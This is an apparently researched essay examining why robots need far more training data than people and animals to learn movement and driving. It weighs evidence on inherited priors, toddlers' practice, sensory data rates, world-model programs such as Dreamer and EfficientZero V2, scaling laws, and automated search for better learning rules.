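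But animals inherit a set of instructions rather than a record of those lives. In people, these instructions take up at most 0.8 gigabytes. Engineers who knew which ones mattered for learning to move could write them as software, without collecting the experience that produced them. For judging what robots lack, an inherited prior is therefore closer to an algorithm than to a dataset. This favours premise 4, which attributes robots' data needs to their algorithms and priors.

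Engineers may be able to create some priors without real experience. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a language model on changing grids of cells, generated by simple, randomly chosen rules, before it saw any text. This prepared the model for language better than ten times as much ordinary web text did. The experiment shows that a useful prior can come from something other than more of the usual data, but it was about language, so it doesn't show that artificial patterns could replace a robot's experience of touching and moving things.

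The length of a prior doesn't indicate how hard it is to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits on one line, but guessing it would take far longer than the age of the universe. Evolution's search was easier because a slightly better brain could help an animal leave more offspring, whereas a nearly correct key is useless. But even in Midler and Pan Vazquez's small simulation, evolution used roughly 40 million passes through the data to save about 1,450, assuming each generation had 100 networks. In 2023, *Complex computation from developmental priors* noted that researchers had not yet systematically discovered powerful network designs through simulated evolution.

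## Practice and sensory experience over a lifetime

Premise 3 covers the learner's childhood as well as its ancestors. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered describes a new driver as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". If childhood works like pretraining, most of the data behind a new skill comes from before the few hours or trials a person spends learning it.

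The essay supports this with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple platform video game so that players could no longer use what they knew about the world. For example, they drew meaningful objects as plain blocks and hid which surfaces a character could stand on. People finished the original game in under 2 minutes but needed over 20 when the main clues about objects were all removed at once. A reinforcement learning program, tested on a smaller version, was largely unaffected by losing most of these clues because it had never used them. Much of the players' speed came from earlier knowledge, but the experiment can't show whether they learned that knowledge or were born with it. People must learn that keys open doors, for instance, but may be born expecting objects to fall.

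### A toddler's million steps

Walking is one of the few skills whose everyday practice researchers have counted. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, filmed babies playing freely in a laboratory playroom. Those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. They covered 701 metres an hour, though they were moving for only about a third of the time, according to Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* The amount varies with the situation, and a researcher on the study wrote in Popular Science that toddlers took about 4,000 steps an hour when the adult with them didn't join in.

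Jarrett assumes six hours of such play a day, or half a toddler's waking time. Over the first 90 days of walking, that gives

2,368 × 6 × 90 ≈ 1.3 million steps

17 × 6 × 90 ≈ 9,200 falls.

The estimate assumes that children are as active all day as they were in the playroom, and that new walkers match the average of a group that includes children with months of walking experience. New walkers take fewer steps and fall more, so the estimate is probably too high for steps and could be too low for falls.

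Recordings from homes also suggest that six hours is a high estimate. *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences Relate to Sitting and Walking* (Franchak, Rousey and Wang, 2026) used sensors sewn into leggings to follow babies through the day. Those who could walk were upright for 35 per cent of their waking time, or 4.2 hours in 12 waking hours, including time spent standing still or propped up. Six hours of playroom activity includes about 1.9 hours of movement, so to match that, a child would have to be moving for nearly half the time it was upright. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day, or 810,000 in 90 days.

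A toddler therefore takes roughly a million steps in its first three months of walking, which is hard to call learning from few trials. But these numbers measure how much practice children get, which may be more than they need. The Hopi babies on cradleboards missed a lot of early movement and still walked at the usual age for their community. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* acknowledges that nobody knew how much leg movement a baby needs before it can walk.

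Children can practise this much partly because falling harms and delays them so little. Watanabe (2020), in *Common Ground*, reports Adolph's finding that in 91 per cent of falls neither the baby nor the adult reacts, and that babies usually carry on within two seconds. A robot that falls may break or need someone to stand it up.

### Movement before birth and during sleep

Babies may also learn about their bodies from movements they make during sleep. Newborns sleep for up to 16 hours a day and spend half of that in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when their limbs often twitch, according to *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep*. That is up to 240 hours of REM sleep in the first month. Twitching starts in the womb, and *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* describes a proposal that the resulting sensations help the brain form its map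 of the body.

Most of the detailed evidence, including work by Mark Blumberg's group, comes from rats. A ten-day-old rat's brain is about as mature as a full-term newborn human's. *Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements* reports recordings from the brains of rats aged 8 to 10 days. When a foreleg twitched during sleep, the part of the cortex that handles sensation and movement became active about a tenth of a second later. When the rats moved while awake, this area stayed almost inactive. At this age, twitches may therefore give the cortex better information than movements made while awake.

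*Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* reports that 74 per cent of neurons in rats' motor cortex responded to sleep twitches at 12 days of age, but only 24 per cent did at 24 days, as more neurons began responding to waking movements.

Twitches resemble the random commands that Li, Zhang and colleagues gave their robots to train a small world model. A baby may use its twitches for much the same purpose, but the recordings show only that sensations from the twitches reach the brain, not that an animal would move badly without them.

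If twitches train the brain, they make it harder to separate what an animal inherits from what it learns. In rats, an inborn circuit in the brainstem produces the twitches, but the brain still has to learn from the sensations that follow. Even a foal that stands within minutes of birth may have learned something about its legs in the womb.

### Robots trained on toddlers' paths

Toddlers rarely walk in a straight line. They turn, stop, step sideways and double back, even when nothing is in the way. Nobody could control how a group of babies walks for months, so *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) used simulated robots to test whether this wandering is good practice.

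The researchers joined walking paths from 15 babies into an hour-long course. One team of robots trained on this course, while other teams trained on squares, circles or straight lines. Every robot started with the same program for a slow but stable walk, and training adjusted 25 of the program's settings, such as step length. Each pair of teams then played 1,000 simulated football matches.

The team trained on babies' paths won 2,888 of its 4,000 matches and lost 75. It beat the straight-line team by an average of 2.74 goals but the square-trained team by only 0.25, so even a few corners helped a lot. Part of the advantage may have come from the amount of training, since the straight-line robots practised ten walks of seven seconds each. However, earlier work suggested longer training on simple shapes would not have helped them.

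A second tournament is better evidence that variety helps, because five of its teams each trained on paths from 15 babies. The team whose paths varied most overall won 3,420 of 5,000 matches and lost 54. Another team, whose paths varied little in shape or length, lost 3,169. The researchers didn't change one kind of variety at a time, so the results don't show which kind matters most. Football rewards sharp turns and sudden stops, so variety might matter less for a robot that only has to cross a warehouse.

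Ossmy and colleagues measured how well the robots walked after training, not how little practice they needed. But every team used the same learning algorithm, so differences in their walking came from the practice. An hour of a child's play may therefore teach more than an hour of repetitive demonstrations, which fits the finding that varied practice helps people learn related tasks. If so, comparing only hours would underestimate how much a child's experience contributes to later skills.

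### Twenty hours of driving lessons

A 16-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already lived for about 140,000 hours. At 16 waking hours a day, about 93,000 of those were spent awake (16 × 365 × 16). This estimate is somewhat high because young children sleep more. If self-driving systems needed three to four orders of magnitude more data than these waking hours, as Patel says, they needed 93 million to 930 million hours, or 2.3 billion to 23 billion miles at an average of 25 miles per hour.

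The LessWrong essay gives mileages for Waymo and Tesla, which the table converts to hours at the same speed.

| | Miles | Hours | Multiple of 93,000 hours | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, public roads | About 200 million | 8 million | 86 | Unknown share |
| Waymo, simulation | Billions | 40 million per billion miles | 430 per billion miles | Yes |
| Tesla, customers' cars under supervision | 10 billion | 400 million | 4,300 | Unknown share |

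Tesla's total falls within Patel's range, but only if every mile contributed to training. Waymo's real driving is about two orders of magnitude longer than the teenager's waking life, not three or four. Its simulated driving reaches three orders of magnitude at about 2.3 billion miles. Halving the assumed speed would double all these multiples but would not change the overall conclusion.

Miles driven are a poor measure of training data. A car carrying passengers adds to the total even if nobody trains on its recordings, and a company may need millions of miles just to check that serious crashes are rare. The cars also had to drive reasonably well before they could cover most of this distance, so the totals include miles driven after much of the learning.

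Waymo trains its cars partly on simulated miles, which it produces with a world model derived from Genie 3, a Google system that generates interactive scenes. A car can practise a dangerous turn many times in such a simulator without learning anything new about real roads. Counting simulated miles as real miles therefore makes the car look less data-efficient than it is, but leaving them out would make it look more efficient than it is, since the car did learn from them.

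If only driving counts, the teenager has 20 hours of experience and Waymo's cars have 400,000 times as much. Including childhood reduces the ratio to 86. The right comparison is somewhere in between, because only some of childhood is useful for driving. A child who runs across a playground learns to judge speed and distance, and one who rides in the back seat sees thousands of junctions, but practising the violin probably doesn't help much with driving.

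After 20 hours, a teenager is also still a novice, while a company wants a system safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. People designed roads, signs and signals for human eyes and reactions, which makes driving easier for the teenager even before either learner has any data.

### How much data the senses deliver

Some estimates count the information a person receives instead of the hours. They vary so much that a person can appear to have far more data than a large language model or far less. Patel estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses, far fewer than the tens to hundreds of trillions he gives for a leading model's training data. According to a calculation in the LessWrong essay, by age 12 the eyes alone have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large collection of training text contains.

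In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a four-year-old has received. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second each and by 16,000 waking hours, which gave about 1.15 petabytes, or 57 times his figure for a language model's training text. The essay revises this estimate using measurements from guinea pig eyes, which imply that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second instead of 80. It also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth more data, because both eyes see nearly the same scene.

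Applying each rate to the 93,000 hours of the driving example removes differences in the age that each estimate covers.

| Estimate | What it counts | Rate | Total by age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader of the LessWrong essay, citing a 2024 paper | All signals gathered by the senses | 1 billion bits per second | 42 petabytes |
| LeCun | Optic nerves, at 10 bytes per fibre | 160 million bits per second | 6.7 petabytes |
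| LessWrong essay | Optic nerves, from animal measurements | 12 million bits per second | 0.5 petabytes |
| Patel, taking 100 billion tokens of 2 bytes each | Tokens for all the senses | About 300 tokens per second | 0.0002 petabytes |

The highest total is about 200,000 times the lowest, mostly because the estimates count data at different stages between the world and the brain's understanding of it. The eye discards a lot of information before sending the rest along the optic nerve. Patel's figure implies a much more compressed description, which might record that a cup is on the table but not the brightness of every point on it.

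None of these totals measures how much a person could learn. An hour of staring at a blank wall sends signals along the optic nerve but teaches very little. The eyes also receive much the same picture from one moment to the next, and according to the essay, even the revised figure doesn't allow for this.

A fair comparison would also include the output of robots' cameras, and a self-driving car may have several recording at once. Hours are a cruder measure than bits, but they apply to people and robots in the same way. GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of data, more than five times the waking life of a 16-year-old. The total amount of experience therefore can't by itself explain why a teenager is more capable than that robot, although the teenager's experience was more varied and included touch.

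### People who cannot see or hear

Patel argues that large amounts of sensory data don't explain people's abilities, because blind and deaf people receive much less of it yet have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer words than his estimate of 200 million, and that smaller number is enough.

Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both blind and deaf. He thinks, from memory, that sight provides over 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and sight and hearing together over 99.5 per cent. Someone with neither sense would then receive less than 1/200 of the usual amount, but can be just as capable wherever the missing senses aren't directly needed. This is strong evidence that the amount of sensory data does not determine how intelligent a person becomes. It also weakens the idea that a robot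 could catch up simply by recording more video.

But the argument is less convincing for movement. A deafblind person still has touch, balance and the sense of where their limbs are. By Byrnes's figures, these senses provide less than half a per cent of the data, but they may be the most useful part for learning to use a hand, and many robots lack them. Losing nearly all sensory data may therefore do little harm if what remains is the right kind.

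Sight also matters more for some motor skills than for general intelligence. In the 1970s the child psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg followed babies who had been blind from birth and found that they sat and stood at about the usual ages, but crawled and walked later. The delay could come from missing visual data or from a lack of motivation. A blind baby may not know that there is a toy across the room to move towards, and so may try less often and get less practice. Blind children do learn to walk, so sight can speed up this learning but isn't necessary for it. Driving does require sight, and general intelligence can't replace it.

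### The next skill

Patel argues that language models need a lot of practice to learn a new skill, even after pretraining. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one. Childhood experience can explain why a person learns a new skill quickly, but a pretrained model also has a great deal of experience. If pretraining does for a model what childhood does for a person, the model should also need little practice to learn the next skill.

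The LessWrong essay points to cases where models do learn quickly. A language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a new programming tool after reading its instructions once. In these cases the model uses information in its input, and its settings don't change. When training has to change the settings, the model may still need many attempts. Similarly, one short demonstration can be enough for a robot to do a simple task, while harder tasks take hours of fine-tuning.

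If a pretrained robot still needed a lot of data to learn its next skill, that would be evidence that past experience doesn't fully explain why people and animals need less. It wouldn't prove that the algorithm is the cause, because the pretraining might have covered the wrong things. Self-driving cars could help separate these two explanations. An experienced driver who moves from France to Britain has to learn to drive on the left, but can reuse nearly everything else. A company could measure how many miles of driving its system needs to make the same change. That would test how well the system reuses what it has already learned, and nobody would have to decide how much of childhood counts as driving practice.

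### Giving a machine the same childhood

Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, so he proposes a comparison in which both sides have the same data. Suppose an existing general learning algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then drove real cars for 30 hours with minimal instruction. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because this would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

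This is the most direct defence of premise 3 against the childhood reply, because on this argument the machine would fail even if it had a childhood. The weak point is the claim that somebody would have given a machine that experience. A company that wants a working taxi has little reason to use 18 years' worth of computation on general experience when it can collect driving data now. The resulting model might also be too large to run in a car. Byrnes mentions both objections about computing power and says he disagrees with them, but doesn't give his reasons there.

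The essay gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. EfficientZero V2 learns a world model and uses it to plan, and it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The driving version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer.

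Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as long as the teenager's lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If the author is right, a machine could learn to drive with less total experience than a person has, although all of its experience would be directly relevant. This would not refute Byrnes, whose test allows only 30 hours of driving. The author agrees with him that researchers still lack some ideas, particularly about how to train a world model whose knowledge transfers to new situations.

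Nobody has run Byrnes's test or tried the author's proposal. A recording of one child's life would not be enough for a full test, because children choose what to look at, pick up and try again. The machine would need a body, or a very good simulation of one, to make those choices itself. Without such a test, the claim that machines would learn less than people from the same childhood is a reasonable guess based on what existing algorithms have failed to do.

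## What could explain the remaining difference

Premise 4 attributes robots' data needs to their algorithms and priors. The main opposing case is the LessWrong essay that Byrnes answered. Its author argues that most of the apparent gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons, and that familiar methods, such as learning a world model, could close most of the rest. These methods usually reduce the data needed by using more computation on each example, so the author doubts that anyone will find an algorithm that needs vastly less of both.

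This is close to premise 4, because priors and world models are software. The essay's author could accept the premise and deny only that some major ingredient is still undiscovered. Model size is harder to fit into the premise, because a larger model needs more hardware.

### What familiar clues are worth

The game experiment in which people's playing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20 also measured how much individual priors help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They told players to use the arrow keys but not what the goal was. They then redrew the game to hide different clues, without changing the layout or the shortest route, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

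| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Objects look like something misleading, such as a ladder that looks like fire | 6.1 minutes |
| Plain objects sit among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
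| All these visual clues are missing | 20 minutes |

General expectations mattered more than specific knowledge. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. Many people gave up on the hardest version until the researchers raised the pay, so its average time may be too low.

In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the researchers hid what the objects were and where a player could walk. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million either way, so hiding these clues reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every clue slowed people 11-fold, as it did in the larger game, the program would still need about 120 times as many key presses as people. A reader of the LessWrong essay concludes from such results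 that people's learning algorithm must resemble ordinary ones, since people stop being impressive without their priors, but these figures don't support so strong a conclusion.

Other priors could explain much of that remaining factor. Players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also changed the direction of gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program was also an early one, and its figure includes only successful runs. The experiment therefore shows that priors account for at least a factor of 11 in this game, but not how much of the gap would remain if people had no priors.

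### Giving a program human assumptions

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested the importance of priors another way, by building them into a program called EMPA. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games, each played by 20 of them. Every object appeared as a coloured block, so players couldn't recognise a key or a monster.

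EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects that move in certain ways, rules for what happens when two kinds of object touch, and conditions for winning or losing. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. Specifying one of them takes about 125 bits, far less information than a large network's parameters contain.

The program learns by comparing these possible games with what it observes:

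p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here θ is one possible set of rules, s is what happened on the screen, and a is the sequence of actions EMPA took. A set of rules becomes more probable if it would have predicted what happened. The starting probability p(θ) is the same for every set of rules, so EMPA's prior is determined entirely by which rules it can consider.

EMPA also chooses actions that will help it work out the game's rules. If no blue block has yet touched a red one, the program plans a route that brings them together, because a single collision can rule out a large share of the possible games. It then uses the most probable rules to simulate plans, favouring those that complete a useful step or move closer to one.

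Tsividis and colleagues scored players on how many levels they completed and how few steps they took. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games and outperformed them on about two thirds. A standard deep reinforcement learning program, DDQN, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on *Zelda*, people and EMPA could finish within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

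Byrnes objects that EMPA is not a deep learning system, so it provides no evidence about how efficiently deep learning can work. He is right that the result doesn't show a larger neural network would learn this quickly. But premise 4 concerns algorithms and priors in general, and EMPA is a working example of how much they can matter.

Priors alone don't explain the result. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with mostly random actions, it failed at many games, even though it could still consider the same rules. Removing parts of its planning method also made it fail more often. EMPA learned quickly because its algorithm could use its priors, much as people who solve the rotated-cursor task need both possible explanations and a way to test them.

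EMPA's assumptions also fit these games unusually well. The researchers expressed its possible rules in part of the same language that defines the games, and gave it a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. They leave open whether the approach would work where the match is less close. No such language defines what happens in a kitchen. When a hand touches a towel, the result depends on how hard the hand pulls and how the cloth has folded, as well as on which two things touched. A robot might have to learn a suitable way to describe objects from data before it could learn new tasks as quickly as EMPA learns games.

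### Practice in imagination

A world model can replace some of this built-in knowledge, because the program learns for itself what its actions do. The Dreamer programs record what happens when they act and train a network to predict the next observations and rewards. They then use the network's predictions to train a policy, making actions that lead to higher predicted rewards more likely. They run the improved policy in the real environment to collect more recordings, then repeat the process.

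*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that a program called DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples, in up to 100 million steps. An experienced person takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. If the steps are comparable, the program needed up to about 4,000 times as many, although the person's count excludes earlier practice. DreamerV3 learned mainly from predicting what it would observe, and much less from rewards, which are rare in Minecraft. A robot could benefit from this too, since it can learn how objects move even during a failed attempt.

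In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) then removed the real trials. They gave a new version, Dreamer 4, a fixed collection of 2,541 hours of Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The program first learned a world model, which predicted the video from the actions. It then learned to copy what players did when they were working on particular tasks, and to predict when they would succeed. Finally, it practised inside the world model, making an action more likely if the imagined result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

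Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long games, but imagined practice helped a great deal with earlier steps. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for a policy that started from Gemma 3, the image-and-text network used in π0.7, and only copied players. An older program, trained on 270,000 hours of video, mostly got no further than making sticks. Its training method inferred players' actions from the video, so Dreamer 4's better data explains part of the difference. Still, the comparison shows that a better method and accurate records of actions can matter more than having a hundred times as much data.

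Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on all the video while hiding most of the recorded actions. With actions for only 100 hours of video, the model gained 85 per cent of the improvement it got from having all the actions, on one measure of how accurately it predicted images. If this holds for robots, a small amount of robot data could make much larger collections of ordinary video useful. The researchers also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could steer the simulated robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl. The researchers didn't test whether a policy trained in that simulation could control a real robot. Accurate images might also leave out the forces a hand needs to control.

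*EfficientZero V2* instead uses a world model to compare several possible actions before each move by predicting what would follow. It chooses the most promising one and trains its policy to make the same choice more quickly next time. It also returns to old recordings and uses its latest model to work out what it should have done, so it can learn repeatedly from one real attempt.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the program's results on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. The mean is misleading because a few very high scores raise it. Breakout alone, at almost 14, accounts for more than a fifth of the total. The program scored only 100 points on Private Eye, where a person scored almost 70,000, and none on Freeway. It also did badly on Seaquest.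 The LessWrong essay attributes such failures to the long searches that some games demand before any reward. A world model can't help much with a reward that the program has never come near.

The program also learned to control simulated bodies. When it received measurements of a four-legged body's position and movement, it scored 926 out of 1,000 for walking after 100,000 interactions. It scored only 433 when working from images, even after 200,000 interactions. The algorithm was much the same in both cases, so a robot's data needs can depend heavily on what its sensors provide. Wang and colleagues leave tests on real robot manipulation for later work.

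Byrnes doubts that these programs are as efficient as their real playing time suggests, because he also counts imagined trials. His example is AlphaZero, which played 40 million games of chess against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learned. People can also replay events in their minds, but they mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings while doing so, which takes up some of the time they could spend collecting new data.

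This is a good objection to the claim that *EfficientZero V2* learns as efficiently as a brain. It matters less for robots, because real trials are scarce and simulated ones don't break real objects. Byrnes himself accepts that such methods are useful when computing power is plentiful and data is limited. But they could explain why people need so little practice only if people also practise a great deal in their imagination. A reader suggested that this might happen unconsciously and very fast, which Byrnes finds implausible.

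### The limit on model size

Larger models usually need less data to reach the same level of performance, so people might learn quickly partly because their brains are so large. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that size could reduce a language model's data needs by a factor of only about ten. The argument rests on a *scaling law*, a formula that researchers fit to the results of training many models:

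L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model could avoid. The other two terms are the extra errors from having too small a model and too little text. A, B, α and β are constants.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best balance, a one per cent increase in either would reduce the error equally:

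αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The error from model size is therefore β/α times the error from limited text, which makes their sum (1 + β/α)B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no error from size. It could reach the same total with a smaller amount of text, D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

In their 2022 Chinchilla study of language models, Hoffmann and colleagues gave α as 0.34 and β as 0.28. With these values, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, a twentieth of the number of synapses in a brain. A model 20 times larger would need about 4.5 times less text, but Patel estimates that people's advantage is between thousands and millions of times. He concludes that people are on a "different scaling curve". This supports premise 4, because a different curve would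 have to come from something other than size.

The limit applies only to models that start with the best balance of size and data for their compute. A robot or car often has a smaller model because it has to react quickly using its onboard computer. Suppose such a model's error from size is nine times its error from limited data. With the same constants, an infinitely large model would need 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700, times less data to reach the same error. The LessWrong essay makes a similar argument about Tesla, whose current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters. The brain has over a thousand times as many synapses. The author thinks size is probably the dominant reason that self-driving systems need so much data. Tesla and Waymo already train their systems in learned simulators, so the lack of a world model can't explain their data needs.

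There is also no good reason to assume that robots follow the same law as text. Patel says that with other constants, there would still be a finite limit to how much data a larger model could save, but that limit could be much higher. If α and β were both 0.1, an infinitely large model would need about 1,000 times less data. The law also predicts average errors on text, while a robot's small errors can build up until it drops something. Some hours of robot data are also far more useful for training than others. Xiaomi's experiment suggests that size matters less than data for its robot model, but the models it compared differed only fourfold in size.

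The formula also describes a particular way of training, used by companies that had plenty of text and so had little reason to get as much as possible from each page. The LessWrong essay reports that training on the same text four times can be nearly as useful as training once on four times as much. It also describes a 2025 study in which Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a model's training text and trained another model to write one document in a pair from the other. Adding the new documents to the training text gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have provided. These gains come from methods and computation instead of new data, as premise 4 predicts. They are still much smaller than the gap Patel describes, and neither result is about movement.

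### A familiar rule for refining movements

In some tasks, human practice looks surprisingly similar to that of an ordinary learning program, though it should look different if people used a much better rule for improving their movements. *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning* (Haith, 2026) compares human practice with a method from 1992.

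In one task, people release a virtual ball that swings around a post, trying to hit a skittle. Haith's model represents the learner as an average throw with some random variation. For a single feature, such as the speed of the throw, it changes the average after each attempt:

μ ← μ + k(r − r̄)(a − μ)/σ²

The average speed is μ, the speed of the latest throw is a, and σ² is the variance in speed across throws. The reward r is higher when the ball passes closer to the skittle, r̄ is the recent average reward, and k sets the size of the change. The average speed rises when a faster than average throw goes better than usual, and falls when such a throw goes worse. The model also becomes more consistent when throws close to its average speed go well.

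People got better at this task over hundreds or thousands of trials, first by choosing better throws and then mainly by becoming more consistent. The model showed nearly the same pattern. It also reproduced gradual improvement in guiding a cursor through a narrow arc with the wrist, and in moving a cursor with both hands when the hands controlled it in a confusing way.

In the two-handed task, the model started with random settings and needed about 1,000 trials to reach the level at which people began. Haith thinks people started so far ahead because they could reason about the task. When he gave the model the same starting ability as each person, it improved at a similar rate over the remaining trials. This is some evidence that people's advantage comes from what they know at the start, and that their slower improvement afterward doesn't require an unknown algorithm.

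But a close fit doesn't prove that people use this rule. Haith chose the learning rates to match how quickly people improved, so the similar speed is not an independent prediction. A reviewer points out that people could see how far and in which direction they had missed, and could have used that information directly instead of relying on a single reward. The reviewer also finds it unsurprising that a model built to change averages and variation can reproduce changes in both. The study didn't test whether practice helped with new targets or tasks, and the journal judges that the method falls short of a general theory.

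A robot using the same rule might still not learn as quickly as a person. Haith's model of the skittles task adjusts only five numbers, and the researcher had already decided that speed and angle mattered. A robot policy may have to adjust billions of numbers and work out from camera images which features of a movement are important. Even if the rule is efficient when a good prior has made the problem small, it can be very inefficient without one.

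The LessWrong essay also argues that a better learning rule is probably not the main missing ingredient. The brain probably doesn't use *backpropagation*, the usual method for working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Its own method has to work with slow, noisy neurons that communicate mostly with their neighbours, limits that computer chips don't have. Rules inspired by the brain haven't outperformed standard ones on the largest models, which makes an easy improvement less likely, though a better rule may still exist.

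### Which explanations are software

We can't assign each explanation a fixed share of the gap, because they affect one another. EMPA's assumptions were much less useful without planned exploration, and a world model trained on one task becomes a prior for the next. Most of the explanations are at least partly about software, which favours premise 4. But engineers may still need data to create that software, and the evidence supports a combination of known ingredients more than it supports one missing algorithm.

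| Explanation | Evidence | Is it software? |
|---|---|---|
| Priors about objects and goals | Hiding visual clues slowed people 11-fold in tests by Dubey and colleagues. EMPA, with built-in assumptions, came close to human efficiency. | Yes, but a robot may need a lot of data to acquire suitable priors |
| Choosing informative actions | EMPA failed at many games when Tsividis and colleagues made it explore mostly at random. | Yes |
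| Inherited rewards | Rewards for novelty helped Agent57 with Atari games that other programs found very difficult. | Yes, if engineers can find suitable rewards |
| Practice in a world model | Imagined practice improved Dreamer 4 without new trials. *EfficientZero V2* did well on many Atari games but failed on some that need long exploration. | Yes, but it needs more computation |
| Model size | The text scaling law limits the saving to about 8.5-fold for a well-balanced model. The limit for robots is unknown. | Partly, because larger models need more hardware |
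| A better learning rule | Haith could reproduce the slower part of human practice with a known rule. | Yes, but there is little evidence that people use a far better one |
| Touch and the body | Numb fingertips make people clumsy, and soft joints reduce the harm from errors. | Mostly hardware, although software can imitate some of the body's springiness |

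## Whether automated research could find a more efficient learner

Premise 5 is that automated AI research could supply better learning algorithms and priors, because both are software. Squirrels and people prove that an efficient learner can exist, but not that a particular search would find one. Whether a search succeeds depends on how many candidates there are, whether a partly right candidate scores better than a wrong one, and what resources each test requires. In Midler and Pan Vazquez's simulations, for example, the same kind of search sped up learning on one task and failed on the motor task.

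We can't infer the odds from evolution's success either. We couldn't ask the question if evolution hadn't produced good learners on Earth, so we would observe a success even if successes were extremely rare. Crows and octopuses make this less worrying, because they also learn well and octopuses' ancestors separated from ours before either had large brains. But they only suggest that good learners are likely to evolve once animals have nervous systems and hundreds of millions of years.

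### How an outer loop works

To find a rule that lets a robot arm learn to catch a ball within 50 throws, researchers could run an outer loop that repeats four steps.

1. A program or AI agent proposes a learning rule, usually by altering an earlier one.
2. An untrained policy practises catching for 50 throws, and the rule changes the policy as it goes. Other untrained policies do the same on other tasks.
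3. The program scores the rule by how well the policies perform after practice.
4. The program keeps the best rules and alters them again.

The score for a rule φ is

F(φ) = average of R(φ, e, s)

where R is the performance of a policy that practised task *e* from random starting point *s*. If every policy gets the same small number of trials, a high score means that the rule is sample-efficient. The average has to cover several starting points because luck matters a lot. In a simulated picking task, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDISCOVER*, report that the same program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in three runs.

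A robot that improves with practice has a better policy, but not necessarily a better way of learning. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, propose a test that separates the two. An old rule and a new one start with the same policy and the same resources, then train it. If *J* is performance on tasks that neither rule has used, each rule's gain is

G = J(after training) − J(before training)

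and the new rule is better if its gain is larger. Its gain should also be above zero, because a new rule could beat the old one merely by making the policy worse more slowly.

### What searches have found

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that started with empty programs, changed them at random and kept those that did best. It produced neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method. Researchers had already used gradient descent for decades, but the search rediscovered it with very little human guidance.

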